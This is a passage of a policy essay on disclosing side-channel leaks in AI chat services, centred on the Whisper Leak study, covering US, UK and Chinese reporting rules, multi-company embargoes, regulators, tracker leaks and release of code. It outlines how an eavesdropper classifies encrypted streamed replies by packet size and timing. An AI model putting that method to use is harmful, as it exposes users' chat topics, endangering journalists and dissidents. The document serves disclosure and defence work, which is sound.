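The bill defines an incident more broadly than current law does, including events "capable of having" an adverse effect on a system's security. Baroness Neville-Jones proposed changing this to "likely to have", presumably because almost anything is capable of causing harm. Under the bill's wording, someone could argue that discovering a leak is itself an incident. That argument is as strained as the similar one under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, and even if it succeeded, the company would have to report only incidents with a significant impact.

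The government also widened the kinds of compromised data that companies must consider when deciding whether to report (Howse, 2026, *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill*). That could make it easier to count intercepted traffic, but only after someone has intercepted it.

For a leak that nobody has exploited, the most useful part of the bill may be the power to investigate, rather than the reporting rules. When ministers introduced the bill, they wanted regulators to be able to "proactively investigate potential vulnerabilities", according to SCL's *Cyber Security and Resilience Bill introduced to parliament*. A regulator that had read about Whisper Leak could then ask a cloud company what it had done in response, without waiting for a victim.

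### China's two-day rule

China's industry ministry, internet regulator and police ministry issued the Provisions on the Administration of Network Product Security Vulnerabilities in July 2021. The rules took effect that September. They matter here because Whisper Leak affected models from DeepSeek and Alibaba.

In *《网络产品安全漏洞管理规定》简评*, a commentary from the law firm Han Kun, Duan and Xie (2021) divide those with duties under China's rules into three groups: providers of hardware and software, network operators, and anyone who finds, collects or publishes flaws. A provider must verify a flaw, repair it and help users protect themselves. It must also send the details to the industry ministry within two days, even if no attack has occurred and no fix is ready.

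China's two-day deadline for reporting flaws applies to product providers. The rules only encourage other people to report what they find, as the wording of Article 6 in HackerOne's *Regulations on the Management of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products* (2021) suggests. Press reports are inconsistent about who must report. Vumetric's *China Taking Control of Zero-Day Exploits* (2021) states that anyone in China who finds a flaw must tell the government, and Lawfare's introduction to a podcast on the subject also puts the duty on researchers.

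In practice, companies can find it hard to refuse when a ministry encourages them to report flaws. In November 2021, an engineer at Alibaba's cloud division discovered Log4Shell, a severe flaw in a logging tool used worldwide, and told the foundation that maintains the tool. Alibaba had not made the tool, so the two-day deadline for reporting to the ministry didn't clearly apply. According to Chinese media, the ministry still suspended its threat-sharing partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company hadn't told it promptly.

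The rules are harder to apply to hosted services. A chatbot's phone app is a software product, but its website and API look more like a network operator's systems. Article 8 requires operators to verify and repair flaws immediately but doesn't mention reporting them to the ministry. Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026*, a guide for lawyers, says operators must report within two days. This may reflect how the authorities now apply the rules, or it may mistakenly combine two provisions.

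DeepSeek would probably have to report the leak anyway. China's Cybersecurity Law covers services as well as products, and requires their providers to fix security flaws, inform users and report to the authorities. The law sets no deadline in hours, but regulations on network data, in force since January 2025, add a 24-hour deadline if the flaw endangers national security or the public interest. China's personal-information law also requires companies to notify regulators when a leak of personal data has occurred or "may occur". The company could still argue that unpadded streaming isn't a flaw, because the 2021 rules don't define a vulnerability.

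The rules restrict researchers more than companies. The Record's *Chinese government lays out new vulnerability disclosure rules* quotes Article 4 as a ban on collecting, selling or publishing information about flaws, which would end most security research. Duan and Xie's Chinese summary of the rule has the word "illegally" in front of those verbs, so it depends on what other provisions forbid. Article 9 contains the important limits:

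- Researchers must not publish before a fix is available, unless they assess the need with the provider and go through the industry and police ministries.
- They must not release tools made specifically for exploiting a flaw.
- They must not give unpublished details to foreign organisations or individuals, except the product's provider.
- They must not publish details of flaws in systems that a network operator is using.

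If a team in China had discovered Whisper Leak, it could have told OpenAI about the leak in OpenAI's service, but not a foreign coordinator or a co-author in London. The last limit may be the most severe for chat services. A hosted chatbot is always in use, so the rule, read literally, could prevent researchers from ever publishing the details of a leak in one, even after the provider fixes it.

### The same leak in three countries

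| | Does an unexploited weakness trigger a duty? | Who learns first? | Does the public find out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | No report. Security claims must be accurate, and HIPAA requires risk assessments for patient data | The company, which may tell the government | Only if the company or the researcher chooses to publish |
| United Kingdom | No report. The company must keep personal data secure | The company, which may tell the NCSC | Only if the company or the researcher chooses to publish. The pending bill would add notices to customers harmed by an incident |
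| China | Yes. The company must repair the flaw and report it, within two days if it is in a product | The company, then the industry ministry | The company must inform users, but researchers usually have to wait for a fix and may never be able to publish details of a hosted service |

On paper, Chinese users have the strongest right to be warned about an unexploited flaw. American and British users depend more on researchers, who are freer to publish than researchers in China.

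### Do early reports help governments spy?

China's rules are officially meant to standardise how people discover, report, fix and disclose flaws, according to The Hacker News' *China's New Law Requires Vendors to Report Zero-Day Bugs to Government* (2021). Mok (2021), in *Provisions for the Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products*, says providers' duties are meant to ensure timely patching and support for users. These aims are reasonable, because a ministry that sees every report can warn hospitals and power companies that use the same product, and can press a vendor that ignores researchers. Four companies never answered Weiss and colleagues, and nobody was responsible for making them reply.

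Critics worry that the reports could reach the state's hackers, who would find a database of unrepaired flaws extremely useful. Industry groups also saw problems in an earlier draft. DIGITALEUROPE's *Joint industry letter on Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities Administrative Regulation* (2019) urged the ministry to align that draft with international practice, including ISO/IEC 29147.

The best-known investigation is a 2023 report for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, by Dakota Cary and Kristin del Rosso. They traced how vulnerability reports could travel from the ministry's database to other bodies, including an office of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency. B2B Cyber Security writes that the report's experts attribute the steady supply of previously unknown flaws in Chinese attacks to that database, but the evidence for this is weaker than the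 evidence for the route. Microsoft suggested in 2022 that a rise in such attacks by Chinese groups probably reflected the first full year of the rules. However, attackers also find and buy flaws themselves, and neither account publicly traces a particular flaw from a company's mandatory report to an attack.

In 2017, the security company Recorded Future found that a national vulnerability database run by China's Ministry of State Security was slow to publish some of the most dangerous flaws, including ones that Chinese hackers were using. That suggests the ministry was willing to put intelligence ahead of public warnings. The finding doesn't show what happens to reports under the 2021 rules, which go to a different ministry, but it makes the critics' suspicion reasonable.

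Other governments are also tempted to keep flaws for intelligence work. The US and UK both have formal procedures for deciding whether to do so or tell the vendor, and the NCSC is part of GCHQ, Britain's signals-intelligence agency. But neither country generally forces companies to report unexploited flaws to the government. When the EU was drafting the Cyber Resilience Act, dozens of security specialists warned in an open letter that rapid reports to governments could be misused for surveillance. The reporting duties that began in September 2026 cover only actively exploited flaws and severe incidents, as Business Quarter's *EU cyber reporting rules enter force* (2026) describes. Reporting an exploited flaw gives away less because an attacker already knows about it.

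Governments are well placed to exploit a traffic leak. However, an early report about DeepSeek's chatbot would add little to the Chinese state's power over DeepSeek's users, because the state can demand their chats directly from the company. The report would be more useful to the state against foreign services with the same weakness, such as OpenAI's or Mistral's.

If McDonald and Bar Or told DeepSeek in June 2025, and DeepSeek reported the leak within two days, the ministry would have known roughly two months before OpenAI's fix and five months before the public. There is no public evidence that this happened. The ministry's advantage would have been fairly small, because the token-length attack had been public since March 2024 and any capable intelligence agency could have built on it. The next leak might not have a well-known predecessor, and a researcher who reports it to every affected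 company at once can't control which governments those companies have to tell.

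## Who else should a researcher tell?

A report to a single provider is rarely enough, because competing services often have the same traffic leak and several companies may handle one chat. Regulators and groups that advise people under surveillance may also want to know about the leak. Each extra recipient could produce another fix or a useful warning, but could also reveal the details early.

### The companies behind one chat

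Suppose someone asks a legal-advice app about a dispute with their employer. The app sends the question through a gateway to a cloud host, which runs another company's model. The host may use serving software, such as vLLM, that outside programmers maintain. Each party controls a different part of the path and needs different information from the researcher.

| Link in the chain | What it can fix | What it needs to know |
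|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Its own chat service, if it has one. Otherwise it can only advise the companies that host its model | Which hosts leak, and that the problem lies in how they stream text |
| Cloud host | The size and timing of packets as they leave its servers | The model, API and settings the researcher tested, with sample recordings |
| Gateway | The stream it sends onward, and the separation of its users' caches | That the host's padding may end at the gateway's server |
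| Serving software | Options for padding or steadier timing, ideally on by default | The version and configuration, with a test that its maintainers can run |
| Application builder | The last connection, to the user's device | A short instruction and a way to check its own traffic |

The host can matter as much as the model. McDonald and Bar Or's classifier scored 98.0% against GPT-4.1 mini when OpenAI served it and 89.7% when Microsoft's Azure did. At 20% recall, the classifier raised no false alarms on OpenAI's version, but its projected precision on Azure's version was 0.8%, which corresponds to about six false alarms in a test of the probable size. A report that names only the model would omit this difference.

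The researchers also tested Meta's Llama models on Groq's and Lambda's servers. Meta couldn't have changed how either company streamed text, but it could have warned other companies that host Llama, including some the researchers had never heard of.

Application developers are the hardest to reach, because many thousands of them may use a popular API and nobody can tell them all in confidence. The host can write to them when it releases its own fix. That message should explain that they still have work to do, since *NetEcho* found that a host's padding can disappear at the developer's server.

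### Keeping a secret among many companies

The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), an international association, publishes guidelines for disclosures that involve several parties. In these guidelines, downstream vendors build on the products of upstream vendors, while peer vendors implement the same technology separately. OpenAI and Mistral are peers, and an app that uses OpenAI's API is downstream of OpenAI.

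FIRST advises everyone involved to communicate clearly, keep the period of exposure short, and prepare for early disclosure. For a traffic leak, the researcher would send each company the same description, along with the results for its own service. The companies would then agree on a publication date and bring it forward if someone disclosed the leak sooner.

FIRST also recommends using a coordinator where appropriate. The best known is CERT/CC, at Carnegie Mellon University in the United States. It finds the right contacts, brings the researcher and the companies together in a shared online case, and then publishes a note. The note lists each company that CERT/CC contacted and whether its product is affected, unaffected or of unknown status. McDonald and Bar Or did not show customers which companies had given no answer about Whisper Leak. Customers could have learned this from a CERT/CC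 note.

CERT/CC normally publishes 45 days after it first contacts the companies, whether or not they have a fix, though it makes exceptions. The researchers began reporting Whisper Leak in June 2025, so a 45-day deadline would have fallen between mid-July and mid-August. OpenAI and xAI might just have finished in time, but Mistral and Microsoft would not have. A researcher who wants a coordinator's help with a leak like this should probably ask for a longer embargo at the start.

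Coordinators have some experience with AI. In 2023, the security company Trail of Bits worked with CERT/CC on LeftoverLocals, a flaw that let one program read data another had left in a graphics chip's memory, including a chatbot's replies. They contacted the major makers of graphics chips, but Apple replied only days before publication in January 2024. A coordinator can't force a company to answer, though it can make a failure to answer more visible. In April 2025, CERT/CC also published a note on two jailbreaks that worked on chat services from several companies.

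National response teams can do similar work. NIS2 requires each EU country to have a coordinator, who can contact companies on a researcher's behalf and involve counterparts abroad. This could help a student whose emails go unanswered, or someone who wants to remain anonymous.

The more companies a researcher tells, the more likely the details are to leak early. Suppose each company has a 1% chance of leaking them during the embargo, independently of the others. With 12 companies, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.99¹², or about 11%. With 28 companies it is 25%, and with 200 it is 87%. The 1% is only illustrative, but the risk grows quickly for any plausible figure.

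Embargoes can also fail without anyone talking. In 2017, researchers told Intel and other chip companies about Spectre and Meltdown, two processor flaws that attackers exploit through side channels. The companies planned to publish on 9 January 2018, but outsiders noticed unexplained changes to the Linux operating system and the news broke on 3 January. Intel had told some large customers by then, including Chinese companies, but not the US government.

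Fixes for traffic leaks are just as visible, because anyone with an account can see a new padding field in the stream. OpenAI's field appeared in its public software library about three months before McDonald and Bar Or published. An engineer who remembered the token-length attack could have guessed the field's purpose. The embargo therefore starts to weaken when the first company deploys its fix, leaving the slower companies' users at risk.

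This embargo also protected less than most, because the token-length attack had been public since March 2024. That favours telling a fairly wide group. The researcher would start with all the hosts and gateways they can identify, then tell the maintainers of serving software, who often work in public, shortly before publication. Application builders would have to wait for the hosts' fixes or the public announcement.

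### A standard form and a central office

Longpre and Appel, with 32 co-authors, proposed a broader system for AI flaws in 2025. They argue that many flaws are "transferable", meaning that a flaw in one system is often present in similar ones. Researchers who find such a flaw often tell only one developer, or nobody, because they don't know what to report or to whom. The proposal has three parts:

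- Researchers would describe flaws on a standard AI Flaw Report.
- Companies would run disclosure programmes that accept safety and trustworthiness problems as well as security flaws. Reporters could remain anonymous and stay in touch while the company reproduced and fixed the flaw, which a plain email address doesn't allow.
- A Disclosure Coordination Center would send each report to everyone who might need it, including model hosts, app developers and government agencies. It would also set the date of public release and deal with requests for more time.

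The centre's main advantage is that it could track who builds on whose model, which no single researcher can do well. But it would hold a collection of unfixed flaws, and under the proposal it would share them with government agencies, among others. If governments are well placed to exploit a flaw, the centre would need to decide which agencies to tell and when.

Traffic leaks need a new reporting centre less than most AI flaws do, because CERT/CC can already handle them as ordinary security problems. There is no such obvious place to report a chatbot that gives bad mental-health advice. A standard reporting form and a list of hosts and gateways would still help.

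Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025) describes plans in April 2025 to build a prototype website for the reports, and discussions with partners about a pilot of the centre. Two months later, McDonald and Bar Or sent their reports with the help of Microsoft's own response team, so at least for them, a central AI office was not yet the usual route.

In March 2025, the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, agreed to share information about vulnerabilities and threats with each other. The members at the time were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The agreement would not have covered several companies affected by Whisper Leak. The attack produced no false alarms at 50% recall on eight models, and six of those ran on the servers of companies outside the forum (xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek and Groq).

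The British and American governments each have an institute that tests advanced AI models, often by agreement with the developers. In 2025, the American institute found conventional security flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, which OpenAI fixed within one business day. But the institute found those flaws through its own testing, not from an outside report, and neither institute had the power to order a company to fix anything. An outside researcher could reasonably send one of the institutes a copy of a report, but not rely on that institute to run the disclosure.

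AI incident databases collect events that are already public so that others can count and compare them. They can preserve the record of a leak after publication, but they are unsuitable for confidential reports. Readers should also check their entries against the original research. For example, *Major AI Chatbots Leak User Conversations to Advertising Trackers* (2026), an entry in the incident monitor run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), covers a 2026 study of advertising trackers in chatbots. The entry's AI-generated summary calls the findings a breach of data-protection rules, although no authority had established one.

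### A report on Whisper Leak

Longpre and Appel's form has fields for system details, timestamps, a description of the flaw, steps to reproduce it, the policies it violates, and tags that help a company set priorities. The table fills in these fields for one service, GPT-4o mini on OpenAI's API, and adds others needed to report a traffic leak. It is a reconstruction from the published results, not the report that OpenAI received.

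| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| System | GPT-4o mini, served by OpenAI through its streaming API, sending about one token per message |
| Timestamps | Research began in January 2025 and reports went out from June. The report should also give the dates of each recording, because services change |
| Description | Someone who records a user's encrypted traffic can often tell whether a chat is about a chosen subject |
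| Observer | Anyone on the network path, such as an internet provider. Needs no keys and no access to the user's account |
| Steps to reproduce | Send 100 phrasings of one question 100 times each, mixed with 11,716 unrelated questions. Add random extra spaces so that caching doesn't distort the results. Record packet sizes and the gaps between them, then train a classifier and test it on 20 phrasings it has not seen |
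| Result | AUPRC of 98.6%, the median of five trials. Sizes alone also gave 98.6%, and timing alone gave 76.7% |
| False alarms | None at 50% recall, in a test of probably about 2,340 background chats. The true rate could still be as high as 12.8 per 10,000 |
| Policy violated | The confidentiality that users expect of their chats. The service complies with TLS |
| Tags | Privacy; passive attack; leaves no trace in the provider's logs; no known use against real users |
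| Other systems | The attack worked to some degree on all 28 models tested, from 11 hosts |
| Possible fixes | Random padding, larger batches or fake packets. All three reduce the leak, and none removes it |
| Who else knows | The other companies notified, and the planned publication date |

The form fits well except for its statistics, which Longpre and Appel designed for flaws in what a model writes. These measure how often relevant prompts produce an undesirable output. A traffic leak has no undesirable outputs, so a company needs the number of false alarms and the number of background chats instead.

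The "policy violated" field would probably cause the most argument, so the researcher could quote the company's own privacy claims there.

Results should also be specific to each company. Amazon, whose models leaked much less, could then use the figures in its own report to explain why it gave the problem a lower priority.

### The tracker study that went to regulators

In April 2026, researchers at IMDEA Networks, an institute in Madrid, reported a different kind of chatbot leak to data-protection authorities. AI companies' web pages contain trackers, which are pieces of code from firms such as Meta, Google and TikTok that record what visitors do. On a chat page, a tracker can pick up a conversation's web address or the title the service generates for it.

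A tracker receives this information because the provider put the tracker on the page. Nobody has to intercept packets or guess what they mean. Padding would make no difference, but the provider can stop the leak by removing the tracker or changing its settings. The main legal question with trackers is whether users gave valid consent, while with traffic leaks it is whether the provider's security was good enough.

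IMDEA Networks' press release, *Your conversations with AI may not be as private as you think* (2026), covered ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Perplexity. *Prompt like a Butterfly, Sting like a Tracker*, a later manuscript by Oliveira, Sanchez and colleagues, extended the study to nine services, all of which used at least one advertising or tracking service. Six of the nine websites and three of the eight Android apps disclosed material from conversations, such as web addresses, titles, prompts or screenshots, to outside companies.

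Grok stood out because, according to *KI-Chats geben Gesprächsdaten an Tracker weiter* (Cornelißen, 2026), its conversation links were public by default and it sent these links and the chat titles to Meta and TikTok. A company that receives a public link can open the whole conversation. The press release describes the early findings as preliminary, and the researchers had shown that trackers could read such chats, but not that they did.

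The tests took place in Spain in May 2026 and used prompts from an imaginary user with a medical condition. *6 of 9 AI chatbots pass chat titles or links to trackers* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the team analysed each combination of settings once because pilot runs had given consistent results. Another team, testing from the United States, found much the same problem that month. *Penny for Your Prompts* (Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues, 2026) examined 42 chat platforms and found that 21 leaked conversation titles to trackers and nine leaked users' exact prompts. Of the 13 general-purpose platforms that leaked such material, 11 also gave trackers the user's email address.

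Cornelißen reports that the IMDEA team sent its findings to authorities in the EU and the UK on 13 April 2026 and notified xAI on 17 April. The team published its first results on 4 May, 17 days after telling xAI. The researchers say that xAI never replied and that Grok's links were still public on 10 September. Oliveira and colleagues write that they also notified the other affected providers.

Spain's data-protection authority, the AEPD, took up the work and on 27 May asked for a discussion at the next full meeting of the European Data Protection Board. Cornelißen dates that meeting to 6 June, but EDPB's *Final Minutes 121st meeting* (2026) give 8 and 9 June. According to the Albanian translation of the minutes, EDPB's *Procesverbali përfundimtar i takimit të 121-të* (2026), the AEPD presented a report on trackers in generative AI services, shared it with the other members, and said it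 had received no complaints yet but expected some. The members took note. The minutes don't name IMDEA, but the subject and timing leave little doubt that the report was IMDEA's.

The IMDEA researchers had brought their subject before about 30 authorities within eight weeks, which is impressive for a voluntary report, but the minutes record no investigation or follow-up work. By contrast, on the next item, smart glasses, the members agreed to prepare a short public document and several authorities volunteered to help.

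It is hard to credit regulators with the changes that companies did make. Perplexity stopped sending conversation addresses to Meta on 3 April, ten days before the authorities received the findings, and Cornelißen mentions a US class action as a possible reason. OpenAI added a notice about outside trackers to its privacy policy on 15 August, but the researchers leave open whether their study had any influence on the notice.

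### Should a traffic leak go to a regulator too?

A regulator is most useful when a company doesn't answer. Several providers ignored repeated messages about Whisper Leak, and McDonald and Bar Or could do little more than write again. A European data-protection authority can demand information about a company's security. It could also ask every chat provider it supervises the same question and compare the answers, which would give it a better view of the industry than any researcher has.

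Users also have rights, but they can't exercise them over a leak they don't know about. "Most users have no way of knowing this is happening", Aniketh Girish of IMDEA Networks said in its press release about trackers. A traffic leak is even harder to notice, because an expert couldn't detect it by inspecting the victim's browser. An authority that waits for complaints may therefore never receive one.

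A regulator can follow up on a side-channel report without repeating the experiment, by asking the company what it tested and why it considers the result acceptable. This matters because regulators may lack the technical staff to assess the report themselves. They can check a web tracker with an ordinary browser's developer tools, but repeating Whisper Leak on one model takes more than 20,000 requests and a trained classifier.

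Premature exposure is a more serious problem. The AEPD shared the tracker report with every member of the board, so a researcher who writes to one authority may inform about 30. That did no harm here because the findings were already public, but if a traffic leak were shared this way before it was repaired, many more people would know about it. The board can keep matters confidential, as it did with two other items at the June meeting, but a researcher can't count on that.

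Governments are also among the most likely eavesdroppers, so a researcher has reason to choose carefully which public bodies to tell. EU law requires data-protection authorities to be independent, and their job is to protect the people whose chats leak. A cyber agency that belongs to an intelligence service has a conflict of interest, even if its staff handle reports honestly. In a country without an independent authority, the researcher may do better to tell no official body before publication.

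Researchers have good reason to tell a regulator about a traffic leak, but usually not on the first day. Companies can deploy padding without an order, and several did so within a few months, so it makes sense to contact them first and set a deadline, then write to a data-protection authority about those that refuse or don't reply. The letter could describe the leak, the results and the company's response without including the trained classifier. For trackers, it makes more sense to tell the authorities at the start, as the IMDEA team did, because the provider installed them deliberately and the report doesn't contain a new method of attack.

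Under the GDPR, people can complain to an authority about the handling of their own data, and they can go to court if the authority doesn't update them within three months. Someone who only sends a tip has no such right. A researcher who used the service from a personal account could file a complaint about those chats, which would be harder for the authority to set aside than a tip.

### Warning the people most at risk

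For most users, a leak of chat topics is an invasion of privacy, but for some it could be dangerous. A journalist might ask a chatbot how to protect a source, or a dissident might ask about a banned organisation. Even a false alarm could draw police attention to such a person.

If researchers wait until November to warn people about a leak they reported in June, those people stay exposed for five more months. But a warning sent to thousands of activists will soon reach the authorities watching them. Whenever a new leak resembles one that is already public, researchers can avoid this dilemma by warning people about the public one. In 2025, for example, the token-length attack was already public, so researchers could have warned people, without revealing anything about Whisper Leak, that an eavesdropper might learn the subject of a streamed chat.

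Organisations that already advise people at risk from the leak should deliver the warning. Access Now, for example, runs a digital security helpline for activists and journalists, and its staff are more likely than a traffic-analysis researcher to know which precautions are realistic. A VPN hides chat traffic from the local internet provider, but in some countries using one is illegal or draws suspicion. A few days' notice before publication would give these groups time to prepare and translate their advice.

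That advice has to be specific, because people who believe that every AI chat is readable may switch to something less safe, such as an unencrypted messaging service. It should name the services that have deployed a fix, explain that a fix may not cover other companies' apps, and say that an eavesdropper is more likely to learn a chat's subject than its exact words.

For the most sensitive questions, the safest choice is a model that runs entirely on the user's device. *Asistentes y agentes de IA*, general guidance for users from Spain's regulator, the AEPD, recommends prioritizing assistants that process data on the device. The guidance doesn't discuss traffic leaks, but a local model sends no stream of tokens for anyone to record. The protection is lost if the assistant searches the web, since those visits can also reveal the subject.

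People at risk also need advice about trackers. A VPN doesn't stop a chat page from sending a conversation's title to an advertising company, possibly with the user's email address. Rejecting optional cookies helps on some services, though Cornelißen reports that trackers on four of the nine services kept collecting data anyway. People whose safety depends on a conversation staying private should also avoid creating a share link, because on all nine services anyone with the link can open the chat without logging in.

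## When should the findings and the code be published?

McDonald and Bar Or kept Whisper Leak private for about five months, while Weiss and colleagues published the token-length attack after six weeks. Organisations that regularly report flaws usually set the waiting time in advance. In November 2026, two of them shortened theirs because AI has made flaws easier to find and exploit.

### The deadlines in use

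CERT/CC (2000) announced a 45-day deadline, which its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* still contained in June 2026. CERT/CC considers 45 days "a pretty tough deadline" for a large organisation and doubts that a shorter one would help. It allows more time when a fix requires changes to a technical standard.

The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, has since taken over the online platform on which CERT/CC ran such cases. *New CISA-hosted VINCE-NT system revealed for coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (French, 2026) reports that the replacement went live on 17 September 2026. CISA has its own version of the 45-day rule. Its *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program*, as it stood in September 2025, allows but doesn't require the agency to publish after 45 days if a vendor doesn't reply or won't agree to a reasonable schedule.

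From 2021, Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used products, gave vendors 90 days to fix a flaw and users another 30 days to install the fix. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, replaced this on 13 November with a simpler rule, under which Project Zero publishes 90 days after reporting a flaw, whether or not it has been fixed. The period falls to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and to 30 days on 3 January 2028. Silvanovich argues that AI makes attackers more likely to find the same flaw before publication, and that they can now work out a flaw from its patch almost immediately.

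Three days later, *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cut the time Anthropic gives other companies from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for the rest, starting with reports from 1 January 2027. Anthropic is less strict with itself, since its rules for people who report flaws in its own products set no date after which they may publish without its confirmation.

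Not everyone has moved this way. The security company VulnCheck's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, revised in March 2026, gives vendors 120 days. In *Responsible disclosure in the age of Vulnpocalypse*, a post on the software company Red Hat's blog, Fox (2026) argues that AI's speed doesn't remove the need for a process built on people and trust.

The table applies these deadlines to Whisper Leak. The dates are ranges because McDonald and Bar Or say only that they began reporting in June 2025.

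| Deadline | When it would have expired | Named fixes in place by then |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 1 to 30 July | None |
| 45 days | 16 July to 14 August | Possibly OpenAI and xAI |
| 60 days | 31 July to 29 August | Possibly OpenAI and xAI |
| 90 days | 30 August to 28 September | OpenAI and xAI, possibly Mistral |
| 120 days | 29 September to 28 October | OpenAI, xAI and Mistral, possibly Microsoft |
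| Actual publication | November | All four |

This assumes that a shorter deadline would not have made the companies work faster, which is doubtful. In 2024, most of the companies that Weiss and colleagues contacted patched within a month. The companies that received the Whisper Leak report had an easier job in one respect, because Cloudflare had already published a working padding method.

### One date for many companies

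A deadline puts pressure on a vendor to fix a flaw promptly, because its customers will learn about the flaw on a known day. Project Zero (2019) explains that when its researchers let vendors choose the date, many fixes took over six months and some never arrived. Vendors have done much better under deadlines. By July 2025, Project Zero had published only 95 of 2,131 flaws without a fix. One vendor responded 40% faster than before, and another doubled the frequency of its security updates.

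Whisper Leak had a much less successful disclosure and names only four companies, out of at least 12, that made fixes. Project Zero usually deals with one vendor with one piece of code to repair, so a missed deadline harms only that vendor and its users. When companies share a design flaw, publishing because one is late also exposes the users of every other company that hasn't finished its fix.

When a vendor refuses to fix a flaw, the usual response is to publish. Project Zero, for example, makes its report public with its own assessment of the vendor's answer. But when several vendors share a flaw, publishing after one refuses can expose the others' users before a fix is ready. If McDonald and Bar Or had published after an early refusal, they would have exposed Mistral's users while Mistral was still working on its padding. If they had waited for every company to fix the leak, however,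 they might never have published.

A better rule is to delay publication only for companies that are working on a fix, and to set a final date for them too. McDonald and Bar Or followed the first half by giving "willing vendors" time before publishing, but they don't mention a final date.

It is also hard to say when a chat service has met a deadline. Azure's padding weakened the attack without stopping it, so engineers could disagree about whether it counts as a fix. Silvanovich describes long exchanges with vendors over whether a flaw is fixed, and says this is especially difficult with code that the vendor doesn't ship to users. Project Zero will still track fixes, but they no longer affect the publication date, an approach that suits hosted services well.

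The extra 30 days for installing a patch make little sense for AI chat services, because a change on the server protects the provider's own users at once. Developers who pass the text on from their own servers need some time, but they can't start on a fix until someone tells them about the leak.

Both CERT/CC and Anthropic allow more time before publication when a standard has to change. A chat provider that asked for the same extension would have a weak case, since Cloudflare added padding without changing TLS.

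The vendors that Project Zero consulted raised a more serious objection to short deadlines. Some companies might decide they can't meet the deadline and stop trying, or fix flaws that have deadlines before more dangerous flaws that don't. This is a good argument against giving a chat provider 30 days to redesign how it times its packets, but a weak one against giving it 60 days to add random padding.

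### An embargo that failed early

The Spectre and Meltdown processor flaws, which were also side channels that affected many companies, are a precedent for a long embargo when several companies have to redesign something together. Chip makers couldn't replace the processors in people's computers, so other companies had to change operating systems and cloud services to work around the flaws. Project Zero allowed 216 days, one of its rare exceptions, and the news still came out six days before the planned date. A chat provider controls the software that causes its leak, and most providers can add padding without working with other companies.

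Chat providers should also plan for an embargo that fails early. If news of a traffic leak broke before a provider had its padding ready, the provider could stop streaming for a few days and send each reply in one piece. This would annoy users but hide most of the traffic pattern.

CISA and American, British, Dutch and Japanese partners wrote *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026) for software makers and online services. The guide warns that long embargoes don't necessarily reduce risk and that embargoes with many participants are more likely to leak.

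### Chats that someone has already recorded

Keeping a flaw secret until it is patched usually does little harm if no attacker learns of it in the meantime. Traffic leaks are an exception, because an eavesdropper can record encrypted chats today and learn how to interpret them later.

Such recordings need little space. A reply of 500 tokens, sent one token at a time, produces 500 pairs, each with a size and a time. If each pair takes eight bytes, the reply takes 4 kilobytes, and a billion replies fit on a 4-terabyte disk. An internet provider could keep that much for years.

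McDonald and Bar Or classified stored recordings rather than live traffic, but they didn't test old ones. The main difficulty with old recordings is that the classifier has to match the service as it was when they were made. One of Carlini and Nasr's classifiers stopped working after about a month.

A later fix doesn't necessarily stop an eavesdropper from training a matching classifier. Anyone with an account can read their own chats, padding included. They could calculate how large each message would have been without the padding and train on those sizes. This should work as long as the provider still offers the same model and groups its tokens the same way. Once the provider retires the model, the eavesdropper needs traffic that somebody saved earlier.

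Each day of an embargo, people send more chats that no later fix can protect. People who know about the leak can decide not to ask a question, use a VPN or choose another provider, but only before they send a message. Nobody has measured how many would, and most people probably wouldn't change what they do. But a five-month delay could matter a great deal to the few who risk arrest for asking about a topic.

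Publishing a traffic leak helps attackers more than publishing most other flaws does. Project Zero argues that releasing details of a few unfixed flaws barely helps attackers, because a report usually covers only one part of an attack, attackers are more likely to be detected after publication, and a patch normally follows soon. With a traffic leak, by contrast, the paper describes the whole attack, the provider can't detect it, and some providers may never fix it. Project Zero also notes that attackers who reuse published flaws prefer design flaws, which take little extra work to exploit.

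Less capable eavesdroppers, such as a local police force or an employer, probably gain the most from publication. A national intelligence agency could already have built on the 2024 paper. At least four teams described side channels in language models in that year alone, so a new side channel is unlikely to stay secret for long.

These considerations favour a short embargo. When an easy partial fix already exists, as it did in 2025, 45 to 60 days seems enough and 90 days seems generous. A leak that needs a new kind of defence would justify a longer embargo. Researchers in China may not have this choice, because the law there restricts what they can publish about a hosted service.

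### What to release, and when

Researchers don't have to publish everything on the same day. The parts of a study help defenders and eavesdroppers to different degrees.

| Part of the study | Use to defenders | Use to an eavesdropper | Sensible release |
|---|---|---|---|
| The idea | Users and other providers learn that they may be exposed | A reason to start recording, or to keep old recordings | On the agreed date |
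| The measurements | Customers can compare services, and providers can judge the risk | Shows which services are easiest to read | With the idea, including counts of false alarms |
| The collected traffic | Other researchers can check the results | Training data for old recordings | On request, to other researchers |
| The trained classifier | A quick demonstration that the leak is real | Works immediately on the same service and subject | To the affected provider only, at least until it has a fix |
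| The code | Providers and app developers can test their own services | Saves programming, but not data collection or access to a network | To providers during the embargo, then to everyone |

Microsoft released more than this. It published the models, the code for data collection, training and simulated defences, and a demonstration program that uses the models to estimate how likely a chat is to be about money laundering. Neither the blog post nor the paper lists the recorded traffic among the released material.

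Releasing the code was reasonable. Chat services badly need outside testing, and Project Zero argues that publishing working examples helps defenders to test and prioritise. Withholding the code would also have achieved little, because McDonald and Bar Or print all 100 target questions and the main settings of their classifiers, which is enough for a competent programmer to rebuild the attack.

Releasing the trained models is harder to justify when a service has no fix, because they could work on live traffic until the service changes. The choice of subject limits the harm, since a classifier for questions about money laundering is of little use to a government looking for protesters, which would have to collect its own data. Releasing a classifier trained on questions about abortion or a banned party would be much more dangerous.

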